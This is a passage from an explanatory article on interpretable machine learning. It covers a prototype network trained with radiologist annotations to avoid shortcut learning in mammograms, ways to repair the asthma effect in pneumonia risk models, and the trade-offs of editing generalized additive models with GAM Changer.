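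They first tried ProtoPNet, an existing network of this type, and it scored well on validation images. But its readable prototypes did not prevent it from learning a shortcut, which was to classify lumps partly by the tissue around them. The prototypes only exposed the shortcut, because some of those for spiky edges contained healthy tissue.

A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the edge on a small number of images, and other images had a box around the whole lump. Barnett and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

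$$\text{usual loss} + \lambda \times \text{strength of matches outside the marked area}$$

The penalty also covers any match between an image and a prototype of the wrong edge type. The effect was measured by taking the 5% of pixels that matched each prototype most strongly and calculating what share fell inside the marked area.

| | New network | ProtoPNet | Black box with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
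| Share of strongest matches inside the lump | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Share on the relevant part of the edge | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |
| AUC for type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |

The new network differs from ProtoPNet in other ways, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. The tuning experiments come closer to isolating it. Without the penalty, networks of the new design focused less on the marked areas but were among the most accurate. The marks therefore seem to have changed where the network focused, while the higher AUC probably came from other changes.

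The AUCs come from only 78 test images, all from one health system. Barnett and colleagues did not test the network on data where a known shortcut no longer works, though they suggest doing so in future work. Their evidence shows that the network relied less on irrelevant tissue, but it does not show how much this would help at another hospital.

The comparison with ProtoPNet still suggests that the radiologists' knowledge, rather than the readable form, prevented shortcut learning, since both networks use prototypes to explain their predictions. Such knowledge can also constrain a black box. Barnett and colleagues say their penalty resembles one other researchers used to reduce gender bias in an image-captioning system. The readable form helped earlier, when the team saw from the prototypes that there was something to fix.

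### Repairing a black box

One repair Caruana and colleagues list for a neural network is to relabel every asthmatic as having died and retrain it. The hospital would then admit all asthmatics, but the model's predictions would no longer distinguish needing care from dying, or show which asthmatics were most at risk.

Relabelling can also worsen the discrimination it is meant to correct. Ghili and colleagues describe a hypothetical college that discriminates against a group of applicants but still admits them at a higher rate because their test scores are much higher. A method that changes past decisions until both groups have equal admission rates would reject more applicants from the group that already faces discrimination.

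Retraining without the asthmatic patients is a cleaner repair. It removes their rows instead of the asthma column, so the model can't learn the same effect from inhaler use. The model then treats asthmatics like other patients, as a GAM does after someone deletes the asthma term. Reweighting, which gives some rows more influence during training, could help if a few asthmatics had missed intensive care and the records showed which ones. Every asthmatic in world B received intensive care, so no set of weights could recover the 25% risk.

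Without retraining the network, a hospital could enter "no asthma" for every patient, using the method that Ghili and colleagues propose. When they tried it on a neural network, it reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy, although their proof doesn't cover such networks. The hospital could then add 0.99 to each asthmatic patient's log-odds, just as an editor would redraw the term in a GAM.

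A readable model therefore adds little ability to correct a single known input, but it makes the result easier to check. An editor can see the asthma term's new value and look through the other terms for traces of the same effect. In a neural network, inhaler use may lower the predicted risk only in combination with certain ages or test results, and the hospital would have to run experiments to find out.

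### Editing out real effects

The same tools let experts remove true patterns. In world A, deleting the asthma term would make the model overestimate asthmatics' risk, and the hospital would admit some patients who could have stayed at home. That mistake does much less harm than keeping the term in world B, so a doctor who is unsure which world applies has good reason to delete it. But Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms are a greater danger in prostate cancer screening, where an editor might reasonably want to lower predicted risks.

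The fall in pneumonia risk above age 100 might also be partly real. Caruana and colleagues note that some people who reach that age may have genes that help them survive. The edit replaces an uncertain estimate with a cautious assumption that further data could disprove.

Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, and the participants disagreed about edits. The model gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The researchers had suggested this edit as a task, which may have encouraged people to make it. Even so, two participants changed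 a pattern they believed was true, for reasons of policy rather than accuracy.

The German clinicians had a similar difficulty. They tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and most curves had some feature a critic could object to. They decided to remove a term only if its problem was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices.

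An edit can also hide useful evidence. Smoothing the jump in pneumonia risk for patients in their late eighties makes the model's predictions more cautious for slightly younger patients, but a hospital that keeps only the smoothed curve loses a reason to examine how it treats its oldest patients. GAM Changer saves every version of the model, along with any reasons the editor records, so a later team can restore the original curve.
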